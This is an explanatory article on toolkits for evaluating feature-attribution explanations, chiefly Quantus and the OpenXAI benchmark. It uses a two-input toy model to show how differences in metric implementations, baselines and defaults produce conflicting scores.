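# Toolkits for evaluating AI explanations, and why implementations of the same metric disagree

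## From an idea of a good explanation to a number

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced its output. Researchers have many methods for doing this but much less agreement on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method.

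Researchers can score explanations with a toolkit, a software package that puts several published measures of explanation quality behind one interface. Quantus and OpenXAI are two examples. The same measure often appears in more than one toolkit, but the toolkits can give different scores for the same explanation of the same model. The causes are mostly mundane differences in formulas or settings, and a model with two inputs is enough to show them.

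### Attributions

An attribution is a list of numbers that give each input feature's contribution to the model's output. A feature is a single input value, such as the brightness of a pixel or a loan applicant's income. An attribution method is a procedure that produces attributions. For images, researchers usually draw an attribution as a heatmap over the picture.

Take the model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input x = (2, 4). The output is 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. How much of that is due to x₁, and how much to x₂?

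One answer is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by 1 raises it by 1, so the attribution is (3, 1). Another answer is gradient × input, which multiplies each rate by the feature's value. This gives (3 × 2, 1 × 4) = (6, 4), which adds up to the output of 10. Both methods rank x₁ first, but x₁ counts three times as much as x₂ in the gradient and only one and a half times as much in gradient × input. If x₂ were 8, the gradient would still be (3, 1), but gradient × input would be (6, 8), which ranks x₂ first.

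Both lists are correct, because they answer different questions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, which is about ten times larger for the second investment. Someone who put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from, needs gradient × input, which attributes $105,000 to the first and $10,000 to the second. A method built for one question will therefore score poorly when evaluated against the answer to the other. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues on these grounds that gradients are unsuitable as the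 correct answer for methods designed to divide up the output.

### Why an attribution needs checking

Anyone can read the model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and check the attribution against it. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights this way, which is why attributions are needed. In the paper that introduced the *Quantus* toolkit, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out that explanations generally can't be checked against known correct answers, as predictions can in ordinary machine learning, and that researchers have no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation.

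Nauta and colleagues found that one in three of the papers they reviewed evaluated explanations only by looking at a few examples, such as heatmaps, and judging whether they made sense. But an attribution that looks wrong may accurately describe a model that has learned something silly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that, with every empirical test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the model, the attribution method or the artificial inputs the test created.

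An attribution that looks right can still misrepresent the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge forms a false belief about why the model made its prediction, with legal consequences. They conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

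The faithfulness of an attribution is the degree to which its numbers reflect what the model relies on. For the small model 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 4), the attributions (6, 4) and (3, 1) could both be called faithful. The list (1, 9) is unfaithful because it makes x₂ nine times as important as x₁, which nothing in the model at that input supports.

### Removing a feature

The usual way to test faithfulness without an answer key is to replace a feature with a stand-in, called the baseline value, and see how the output changes. The feature can't simply be removed, because f needs two numbers to compute anything. Any deliberate change to a feature, made to see how the output responds, is called a perturbation.

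With a baseline value of zero, removing x₁ gives f(0, 4) = 4, a drop of 6, and removing x₂ gives f(2, 0) = 6, a drop of 4. These drops match gradient × input exactly, so this test favors gradient × input over the gradient. Adding 1 to each feature in turn favors the gradient instead, because the output changes by 3 and by 1, which are the gradient's values.

A baseline of zero can also carry meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so a zero there does not represent missing information. On the small model, if the baseline is 1 for both features, removing x₁ gives f(1, 4) = 7 and removing x₂ gives f(2, 1) = 7, so the features tie with drops of 3. With a baseline of 2, removing x₁ changes nothing because x₁ was already 2, while removing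 x₂ lowers the output by 2. Changing only the baseline has taken x₁ from the more important feature to an irrelevant one.

This happens with real networks too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using more than 2,000 images. Their metric (a metric is a rule that gives an attribution or an attribution method a score) was Deletion, which replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and counts a fast fall in the output as a good sign. The order of the methods from best to worst depended heavily on the baseline value. Their result for linear models, the class to which 3x₁ + x₂ belongs, suggests why: gradient × input is among the optimal attributions when the baseline value is zero, and the plain gradient takes its place when the perturbation adds random noise between 0 and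 1. On the small model such noise moves a feature by 0.5 on average, and so moves the output by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, in the same three-to-one proportion as the gradient. (The output rises here, so only the size of the change follows the gradient.)

### Three attribution methods

Comparisons of toolkits keep returning to three methods, all of them built from gradients.

Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the output most. It gives (3, 1) for both 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂, even though increasing x₂ lowers the output in the second function.

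Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The results add up to f(x) − f(x′). The averaging also detects features whose effect has levelled off by the time the input reaches its actual value. The small model's gradient is the same everywhere, so a zero baseline gives (6, 4) again.

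GradientShap draws many baselines at random. For each one, it takes the gradient at a random point between the baseline and the input, then multiplies that gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. The attribution is the average of these products. If half the draws start from (0, 0) and half from (2, 2), the attribution for the small model is the average of (6, 4) and (0, 2), which is (3, 3). *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that with one fixed baseline, the method becomes a random estimate of Integrated Gradients. The version in Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, also adds random noise to the input, according to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*.

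### Four steps to a score

A published faithfulness score is the result of four steps. Someone chooses a quality that a good explanation should have, writes a formula for it, implements the formula in code with particular settings, and reports the output.

Choosing to measure faithfulness still leaves open which test to use. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. The tests often differed from paper to paper, though they rested on a few shared assumptions. Removal tests assume that features contribute independently. The small model fully satisfies this assumption, but a model that multiplied its two inputs would violate it. Removing either input would reduce the output to zero, so the two drops would add up to twice the original output.

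The next step is to choose a formula. One candidate uses only the order of the attributions. Features are removed from the highest attribution down, the outputs along the way are added up, and a lower total is better. The gradient and gradient × input both rank x₁ first, so in both cases the output goes from 10 to 4 to 0 and the score is 14. Another candidate uses the size of the attributions. It averages the squared gap between each feature's attribution and the drop in output that the feature causes. The metric Infidelity, which several toolkits implement, is related to this formula. Gradient × input has no gaps and scores 0, while the gradient is off by 3 on each feature and scores 9. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "faithful", but only the second distinguishes the two sets of attributions.

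Suppose everyone settles on the size formula. A programmer still has to decide what value replaces a removed feature, whether to average the squared gaps or add them, and whether to rescale the attributions first. The code that results, with all these decisions in it, is an implementation of the metric. A few of the possible outcomes on the small model, where lower is better:

| Choices in the code | Gradient (3, 1) | Gradient × input (6, 4) |
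|---|---|---|
| Baseline value 0, average the squared gaps | 9 | 0 |
| Baseline value 0, add the squared gaps | 18 | 0 |
| Baseline value 1, average the squared gaps | 2 | 5 |
| Baseline value 0, average, attributions rescaled to sum to 1 | 20.81 | 21.06 |

Adding instead of averaging doubles the gradient's score and does no other harm. Changing the baseline value reverses the order of the two attributions. This is unfair to gradient × input, which has a baseline of zero built into it; Integrated Gradients computed from a baseline of 1 would come out as (3, 3) and score a perfect 0. But the code doesn't check whether the baselines match. It uses whatever list of numbers it receives. The last row is closer to a mistake, because it shrinks the attributions to fractions but leaves the drops at 6 and 4, so the score mostly measures the shrinking. The program still runs and returns two plausible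 numbers in the wrong order. Hedström and colleagues describe a similar problem in the research literature, where differing parameters, preprocessing and normalisation lead to different and sometimes contrasting results.

Papers seldom report the score for a single input, and an average also depends on which inputs are included. At x = (1, 1), the gradient and gradient × input are both (3, 1), the drops from a zero baseline are 3 and 1, and both attributions score 0. The gradient scored 9 at (2, 4), so its average over the two inputs is 4.5. If a table gives only "4.5" and the name of the metric, the reader has to guess which inputs were averaged and which of the other choices above were made.

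### Two metrics, or one metric twice

Some scores disagree because the metrics measure different things, not because of the software. The order formula and the size formula are two such metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies the strongest form of this disagreement, in which two faithfulness formulas rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The choice of formula then partly decides which explanation counts as more faithful. In the comparisons in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), differences in mathematical formulation also contributed significantly to disagreement between metrics. Many reported disagreements between attribution methods likewise arise because the methods compute different quantities, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) remarks that agreement would then be the strange result.

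The rows of the table share one name and one formula, so a reader who meets that name in two papers will assume that the numbers are comparable. But the disagreement between implementations can be very large. In the 2023 survey *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues computed Infidelity for a single image of a handwritten digit with the metric's original code and with three toolkits, leaving every setting at its default. For the same Integrated Gradients attribution, the scores ranged from 1.21 to 24,780.

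Toolkits should help with this, because everyone who calls the same function gets the same baseline value and the same averaging. Hedström and colleagues built Quantus partly to replace ad hoc procedures with reproducible ones. But they also warn that scores can be highly sensitive to a metric's settings, and they let users change those settings freely. A user who accepts the defaults has still chosen a row of the table, perhaps without knowing there were others. It is still unclear whether toolkits remove the disagreement between implementations or only move it into their defaults, where users don't see it.

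## Quantus and the other metric libraries

The defaults in Quantus are easy to find because its developers document all of them, but it is harder to tell how much each one matters. RegionPerturbation, a faithfulness metric for images that Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a good test case. It applies the order formula from the small model to an image, using square patches of pixels instead of single features.

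### One call from start to finish

The user supplies a model, some inputs, the labels to explain and the attributions. In the Quantus README, these are a small pre-trained network, 24 handwritten digits with their labels, and attributions computed with Captum. The user can instead pass in a function that computes the attributions, which some metrics require. Max-Sensitivity, for example, measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, so the code has to compute attributions for the changed inputs.

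The user then creates the metric with its settings and calls it on the data. The documentation of Quantus gives these defaults for RegionPerturbation:

| Step | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the attributions | Divide by the maximum, keep the signs | No rescaling, another rescaling function, absolute values |
| Choose the regions | 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, highest attributions first | Any size or number, lowest first, random order |
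| Replace them | Black | White, mean, random or uniform values, or the user's own function |
| Run the model | Convert outputs to probabilities | Raw outputs |
| Report | A list of outputs for each image | One aggregate score |

Rescaling makes no difference here because it doesn't change the order of the attributions, but taking absolute values can. For the model 3x₁ − x₂ at (2, 8), the output is −2 and gradient × input gives (6, −8). With signed attributions, x₁ is set to zero first, and the output goes from −2 to −8 to 0. With absolute values, x₂ is set to zero first, and the output goes from −2 to 6 to 0. Lower is better for this metric, so the same attribution looks good with signs and bad with absolute values.

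The default patch settings cover a much larger share of a small image than of a large one. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, 100 patches cover about 13% of the area if none overlap. The example on the metric's documentation page uses handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. A single patch covers 8% of such an image, and only nine patches fit side by side, which together erase nearly three quarters of it.

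Black is also an awkward baseline value for these digits, which are white on a black background. Painting an empty patch black changes nothing, so the metric scores every empty patch as irrelevant, even though a network may well rely on empty space, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

The conversion to probabilities uses softmax, which turns a model's raw outputs for all classes into positive numbers that sum to 1. If a model has two classes with raw outputs of 10 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 99.995%. If removing a region then lowers that class's raw output from 10 to 4, a 60% drop, its probability only drops to 98.2%.

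Defaults also differ between metrics in the same toolkit. In Quantus, RegionPerturbation rescales attributions by default, but Infidelity leaves them unchanged, which suits a metric that compares their size with changes in the output. Quantus' *Getting Started* guide explains that some metrics require rescaled or unsigned attributions while others are more flexible, and encourages users to read each metric's documentation first.

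### Six categories

Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories. For each category, the table gives one example, the number of metrics that Hedström and colleagues counted in their 2023 paper, and the number in the README of the current release, version 0.6.0.

| Category | Example | What the example measures | 2023 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | Whether the summed attributions of random sets of features correlate with the change in output when a baseline value replaces them | 9 | 12 |
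| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | The largest change in the attribution among slightly altered inputs | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Pointing Game | Whether the highest attribution lies on the target object | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Complexity | How evenly the attributions spread over the features (their entropy) | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test | How far the attribution moves when the model's weights become random | 2 | 4 |
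| Axiomatic | Completeness | Whether the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 | 37 |

The categories can favor different attributions even on the small model 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 4). The gradient (3, 1) is the same at every input, so it gets a perfect Max-Sensitivity of 0, while gradient × input changes whenever the input does. The gradient also scores better on Complexity, with an entropy of 0.56 against 0.67 for gradient × input, which is (6, 4). But with a zero baseline, the gradient fails Completeness because its values add up to 4 and the output is 10, while gradient × input passes. Complexity doesn't depend on the model, so the attribution (10, 0) would get a perfect entropy of 0 even though it gives x₂ no credit.

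Localisation metrics have a similar weakness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful attribution highlights the water and fails the Pointing Game. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn about this case and advise against judging an explanation method by any single metric.

Assigning metrics to categories is partly subjective. Quantus lists Infidelity under faithfulness, while Le and colleagues put it under continuity, their term for stability under small changes to the input.

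In the 2023 count, Quantus had far more metrics than the other libraries. Captum and AIX360 (AI Explainability 360) had two each, and TorchRay, a PyTorch library, had one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still ranks Quantus as having the broadest range, though its table repeats the old figures that add up to 27. The totals also overstate the variety somewhat, since three of the four randomisation metrics are versions of the same test.

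### Replaceable settings

Hedström and colleagues argue that no metric suits every task, and that evaluations must fit the application, the data, the model and the people who will use the explanation. They therefore let users replace almost any part of a metric. For instance, a user can blur a patch instead of painting it black, using a Quantus function whose blur window is 15 pixels wide by default. Users can also write their own function if it takes the same arguments and returns the same type of result.

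Under a rule in the Quantus README, each configuration of a metric's initial settings counts as a separate metric. For example, the README counts Max-Sensitivity with 10 samples and Max-Sensitivity with 20 samples as two metrics. By this rule, RegionPerturbation comprises at least 30 metrics, because it has three orders of removal, five named baselines and the option to keep or drop signs. Varying the patch size adds more.

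Under this rule, choosing between probabilities and raw outputs doesn't create a new metric, because the choice is a setting of the call, but it can still change the scores. The README's example of a large evaluation uses raw outputs, while a direct call to RegionPerturbation uses probabilities by default. For large evaluations, Quantus has a function that runs many metrics on many attribution methods and combines the scores for each pair, for example by averaging.

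By default, the toolkit prints a warning about influential settings whenever a user creates a metric. The *Getting Started* guide explains how to turn the warnings off for repeated runs, such as those in a large comparison.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) adopted the recommended defaults "with several modifications", partly to save computing time and partly to match common practice. One modification was to keep the signs of attributions for every metric except Max-Sensitivity. The paper also used Quantus scores on a validation set to choose the network layers and formulas for several attribution methods, so the metric settings influenced the attributions as well as their final scores. The paper's supplementary code includes the full configurations, which allows other researchers to repeat the procedure.

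*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on two families of image models. It holds every Quantus setting fixed because baselines and masking thresholds vary from study to study. This makes the comparison within the paper fairer, but it can't show whether another baseline would have ranked a different method first. Picard and colleagues' results with Deletion give some reason to think it could have.

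### Unverified implementations

Quantus' developers acknowledge that the researchers who proposed the metrics have not verified the toolkit's versions, so any of these may differ from what those researchers intended. The developers consider such differences likely and give three reasons in the toolkit's guidelines: researchers mostly don't publish their source code, some papers don't define the metric mathematically, and some leave out the settings. A programmer implementing such a metric has to guess the missing details.

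These reasons don't explain every difference. Infidelity has a published formula and public code, yet Le and colleagues got different scores from different toolkits. The developers of a general toolkit need defaults that work for many models and kinds of data, and these may not match the settings of the original experiment.

The guidelines list three choices that usually have a large effect on results: the perturbation function, the rescaling of attributions, and whether to keep their signs. They also recommend scoring a random attribution as a control, which is easy to do and catches many problems. If random numbers score as well as Integrated Gradients, the metric isn't working in that setting. However, the control can't detect disagreement about the real methods, since two configurations may both rank random numbers last but differ on which method ranks first.

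### The 2023 census

Le and colleagues reviewed the available toolkits in a 2023 survey. They searched GitHub on 1 December 2022 and found 48 repositories. They dropped those that had neither a paper nor adequate instructions, then added candidates from a web search and from the program of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2022. They kept only toolkits with at least one metric for explanations. Of the seventeen that remained, twelve were purely for evaluation and five were explanation libraries that included some metrics.

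The 17 toolkits implemented 86 metrics. Two annotators matched each metric to twelve criteria for good explanations that Nauta and colleagues had proposed. No toolkit had a metric for five of the twelve:

- the complexity of the feature interactions in an explanation
- its format and structure
- the information it gives about probabilities
- its relevance to users' needs
- the control it gives users

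Le and colleagues suspected that user studies would suit some of the missing criteria better than software would, so not all the gaps are oversights. Quantus covered six criteria, more than any other toolkit, and eight toolkits covered only one.

Coverage was also uneven across data types and explanation types. Eleven toolkits supported images and nine supported tables, but only one supported graphs and only one supported time series. Most metrics were for attributions or heatmaps, while decision trees and prototypes (typical examples that stand for a class) had two metrics each.

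The census also scored each toolkit from 0 to 5 on maintenance, contact with users and documentation. Captum and InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, got full marks. Quantus and AIX360 each lost one point, for contact with users. Several of the smaller evaluation toolkits did much worse, including one whose only point was for documentation.

### Libraries with fewer metrics or a narrower purpose

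Captum's *Metrics* page documents two functions for evaluating attributions. One computes Infidelity and has no default perturbation, so users must supply their own. The other computes a version of Max-Sensitivity and, by default, tries ten random changes of at most 0.02 to each input value. AIX360 has two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity. InterpretDL had more in the 2023 census, including Infidelity, the Pointing Game and several deletion tests.

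*BEExAI* (2024) handles the whole process, from preparing a dataset and training a model to scoring the explanations. This removes some choices that Quantus leaves to the user, but the toolkit works only on tabular data. It includes nine metrics and eight explanation methods, and its developers ran it on 50 datasets. AttriBench offers metrics for PyTorch models, both as simple functions for small jobs and in a more flexible version that can spread large evaluations over several GPUs.

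### Text and language models

For years, most of these metrics were designed for images. Removing a word from a sentence, unlike blacking out a pixel, may make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. *ferret* (2022) was an early toolkit for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It has three faithfulness metrics and three plausibility metrics, which compare attributions with words that people marked as important.

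Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues built *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for text classification, because they found that Quantus, OpenXAI and BEExAI had no metrics specific to text. They replaced two of ferret's faithfulness metrics, which delete whole words, with "soft" versions that perturb words partially, because earlier research had found complete removal inaccurate.

Their test on movie reviews shows that using a shared toolkit doesn't by itself settle which attribution method is best. Of the eight methods tested, Saliency scored best on both soft metrics. On another faithfulness metric, which tracks the model's performance as the most important words are removed, DeepLIFT scored best and Saliency scored worst. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, scored best on the fourth metric. The paper's text calls DeepLIFT the most faithful method overall, particularly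 on the soft metrics, but the table doesn't support this.

Generated text complicates evaluation further because each word is a separate prediction with its own attribution. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that handles both classification and generation for models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. It includes ten attribution methods and two faithfulness metrics, Deletion and Insertion. Insertion reverses Deletion by putting features back, and gives a better score when the output rises quickly. Of the five language-model libraries the paper compares, only Interpreto and Captum combine support for generation with faithfulness metrics. Interpreto also has seven metrics for explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that people can label.

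Two of Interpreto's defaults could surprise someone coming from Quantus. Its attribution methods explain the model's raw outputs, because softmax makes each class's score depend on the others. Its gradient-based methods, including Saliency, also multiply the gradient by the input unless the user switches this off. On the small model, this changes the attributions from (3, 1) to (6, 4). Two toolkits could therefore use identical metric code and still give "Saliency" different scores, because they would be scoring different attributions.

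Quantus has only begun to support text. Version 0.6.0 added initial support for Hugging Face text classifiers, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

### Other additions since 2025

Several new libraries test attributions on cases with known answers, which avoids the problem of removing features. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs models whose behavior is known with synthetic data, and checks attribution methods much as unit tests check software. Its developers found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, so the code that produces attributions needs checking as well as the code that scores them. *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates artificial time series with a known important stretch and measures how well attributions find it. A model might still solve the task without using that stretch, so an attribution that missed it could be right.

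Other developers have built tools to evaluate explanations that are not attributions to input features. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) introduces a framework for scoring prototype-based explanations. The developers of Quantus point users to a separate toolkit, quanda, for methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. quanda's *Quickstart* recommends ready-made benchmarks because many of its metrics need information that users rarely have, such as which training examples are mislabeled.

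*Bergson* (2026) is a library for the same kind of tracing in large models. One of its metrics compares the predicted effect of training examples with the effect measured over hundreds of retraining runs. This comes closer to a direct check than anything available for most feature attributions, but it is impractical for large language models. For those, Bergson includes a set of synthetic facts that tests whether a method can retrieve the training examples that imply a given statement.

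### Which toolkits are still maintained

Captum is active. piwheels' *captum* page lists version 0.8.0 in March 2025 and version 0.9.0 on 17 April 2026. Version 0.8.0 improved attributions for large language model prompts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

Development of Quantus has been slower. Hedström and colleagues released its latest version, 0.6.0, on 21 July 2025. Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* page, last updated in December 2025, shows 58 open issues and no new code after that day. The README still describes the toolkit as under active development. Researchers still use it, as the 2026 papers show, but they may have to wait for bug fixes.

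AttriBench looks dormant. DepScope's *attribench* page lists the last update as 6 March 2024 and gives the package no points for maintenance. Its metrics may still work, but anyone who starts a project with it now will probably have to fix compatibility problems on their own.

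## How OpenXAI scores and ranks explanation methods

Quantus is a library that scores whatever model, data and attributions its user supplies. Two people who use it to test the same attribution method may get different scores because they trained different models. A benchmark fixes the data, the trained models and the settings, so that only the attribution method varies. OpenXAI is a benchmark for tabular data, such as loan applications with one row per applicant and one column per feature.

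Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues presented OpenXAI at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. A revised paper with the same title (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) has different formulas, settings and results. The formulas and settings below come from the revised paper unless the text mentions the conference paper.

### Data and models

OpenXAI has one synthetic dataset, with 5,000 rows and 20 features. Its generator, SynthGauss, works in three steps:

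1. It assigns each row to one of ten clusters and draws the features from a normal distribution around the cluster's center. The first cluster is centered at 6 on the first feature and 0 on the others, the second at 6 on the second feature, and so on. Within a cluster, the features are independent.
2. For each cluster, it draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature, then sets each weight to zero with a probability of 75%. About five features matter in a typical cluster.
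3. It computes a probability for each row from the weighted sum of its features and gives the label 1 to rows above the median.

The independence is meant to avoid a problem with earlier synthetic datasets. If the labels depend on a feature A that is correlated with another feature C, a model can use C instead and still predict well. A test based on the data would then give a lower score to an attribution that correctly points to C.

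The other seven datasets are real. Each of the eight comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Features | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, network |
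|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Generated label | 5,000 | 20 | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 20 | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| HELOC | Repayment of a home equity credit line | 9,871 | 23 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 13 | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| COMPAS | Violent crime if released on bail | 6,172 | 7 | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Financial distress within two years | 102,209 | 10 | 93.8% | 93.4% |
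| Pima Indians Diabetes | Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| Framingham Heart Study | Heart disease | 3,658 | 15 | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The German Credit network is wrong almost 40% of the time. An attribution can still be faithful to an inaccurate model, so the scores are valid, but they may not carry over to a model that people would use in practice.

### Attribution methods

OpenXAI includes Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP, gradient × input, LIME and Integrated Gradients, along with a control that assigns random numbers to features. Vanilla Gradients uses the unmodified gradient, including its sign. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the other features.

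OpenXAI's Integrated Gradients omits the final step of the usual formula, which multiplies each feature's averaged gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline. For the model 3x₁ + x₂, with features that differ from the baseline by 2 and 4, this changes the attribution from (6, 4) to (3, 1), the same as the plain gradient. This omission has a large effect on the rankings.

### Prediction gaps

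Two of the metrics test faithfulness without an answer key. They add a little random noise to some features and measure how far the predicted probability moves:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise on the k most important features

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise on all the other features

PGI stands for prediction gap on important feature perturbation, and PGU stands for prediction gap on unimportant feature perturbation. The attribution determines which features count as important. A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

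For example, suppose a logistic regression converts the sum 3x₁ + x₂ − 10 to a probability. At (2, 4), the sum is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Adding noise of +0.1 or −0.1 to x₁ changes the sum by 0.3 and moves the probability to 0.574 or 0.426, a gap of 0.074 either way. The same noise on x₂ moves the probability to 0.525 or 0.475, a gap of 0.025. With k = 1, an attribution that ranks x₁ first therefore gets a PGI of 0.074 and a PGU of 0.025, and one that ranks x₂ first gets these values swapped.

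These scores depend only on the order of the attributions. The gradient and gradient × input both rank x₁ first at (2, 4), so they get the same scores. If x₂ were 8, gradient × input would rank x₂ first, and its PGI would fall to about a third of the gradient's. PGI needs no baseline value because it changes features slightly instead of replacing them, but this gives the gradient an advantage over methods that divide the output among the features.

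### Agreement with a ground truth

Six more metrics compare an attribution with a ground-truth explanation, an attribution that the benchmark takes as correct. Four of them look only at the K most important features in each list. Take a model of loan applications with these values:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

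Ignoring signs, the ground truth ranks the features income, debt, savings, age. The attribution swaps debt and savings, and it also has the wrong sign for debt. With K = 3, the scores are:

| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-K lists ÷ K | 3/3 = 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank ÷ K | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign ÷ K | 2/3 |
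| Signed-rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same rank and sign ÷ K | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n), for all n features | 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order ÷ all pairs | 5/6 |

With K = 2, feature agreement drops to 1/2, because the attribution's top two features are income and savings. To avoid depending on one value of K, OpenXAI computes the first four metrics over a range of K values and reports the area under the resulting curve.

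### Does the ground truth deserve the name?

Agarwal and colleagues define the ground truth in the appendix as the coefficients of the logistic regression, although the main text describes the synthetic data as its source. The results follow the appendix definition. They give agreement scores for the logistic regressions on all eight datasets, including the seven without generated ground truth, but none for the neural networks.

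The coefficients describe the model itself, but comparing explanations with them guarantees that some methods will score well. The gradient of a logistic regression is p(1 − p) times its coefficients, where p is the predicted probability. That factor is always positive, so the gradient puts the features in the same order as the coefficients and gives them the same signs. Averaging such gradients, as SmoothGrad and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients do, preserves both. The plain gradient and these two methods therefore get perfect or nearly perfect scores on every dataset. These scores are a useful check that the code works, but they are little help in choosing a method for a model that nobody can read.

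Gradient × input and SHAP also predictably fail this test. On Give Me Some Credit, their feature agreement is 0.124 and 0.140, below the 0.197 of random numbers. Both methods divide the output among the features, so the coefficients are the wrong reference for judging them, and these scores don't show that SHAP is worse than guessing.

The generated weights wouldn't necessarily be a better answer key. Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that the most accurate model trained on such data must rely on the features that determine the labels, but they assert its central step, that a model relying on other features could always be made more accurate, without deriving it. The theorem also covers only the best possible model. The logistic regression can't be that model, because it has a single set of coefficients for ten clusters with different weights. The network comes closer, but its accuracy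 is still only 90.3%.

### Stability and fairness

Three metrics measure whether similar inputs get similar attributions. Relative input stability (RIS) divides the relative change in the attribution e by the relative change in the input, and takes the worst case among slightly altered inputs x′:

RIS = max over x′ of (‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) ÷ (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖)

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A score of 1 means that changing the input by 1% changes the attribution by at most 1%. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces x in the denominator with the output of the network's first layer, and relative output stability (ROS) replaces it with the predicted probabilities. Quantus has separate versions of all three. OpenXAI reports the logarithms of these scores, so a score of 1 becomes 0.

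The conference version instead divided each feature's change by that feature's own value before computing the length, so a feature with almost no importance could dominate the score. If an attribution moves from (3, 0.01) to (3, 0.02), the revised formula gives a change of about 0.3%, while the old one gives 100% because the second number has doubled.

For fairness, OpenXAI computes any of these metrics separately for two groups, such as men and women, and compares the averages:

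disparity = |average score for the majority − average score for the minority|

A small disparity is good, but it doesn't mean that the attributions are accurate. Random numbers that are equally useless for both groups would also have a small disparity. A large disparity may also come from the model or the data, for instance if the model's probabilities respond more strongly to noise for one group.

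### What the fixed settings exclude

A benchmark's settings apply to everyone, which makes the scores comparable but also limits what they mean.

| Setting | Value in the revised paper | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for PGI and PGU | Standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled to run from 0 to 1, 100 samples | Large changes, such as removing a feature |
| Number of top features | Apparently up to a quarter of them | The order of the less important features |
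| Noise for stability | Standard deviation of 0.00001, 1,000 samples, of which 100 with an unchanged prediction are kept | Changes that a person would notice or that flip the prediction |
| Inputs | The first 1,000 test rows | Later rows in the larger datasets |
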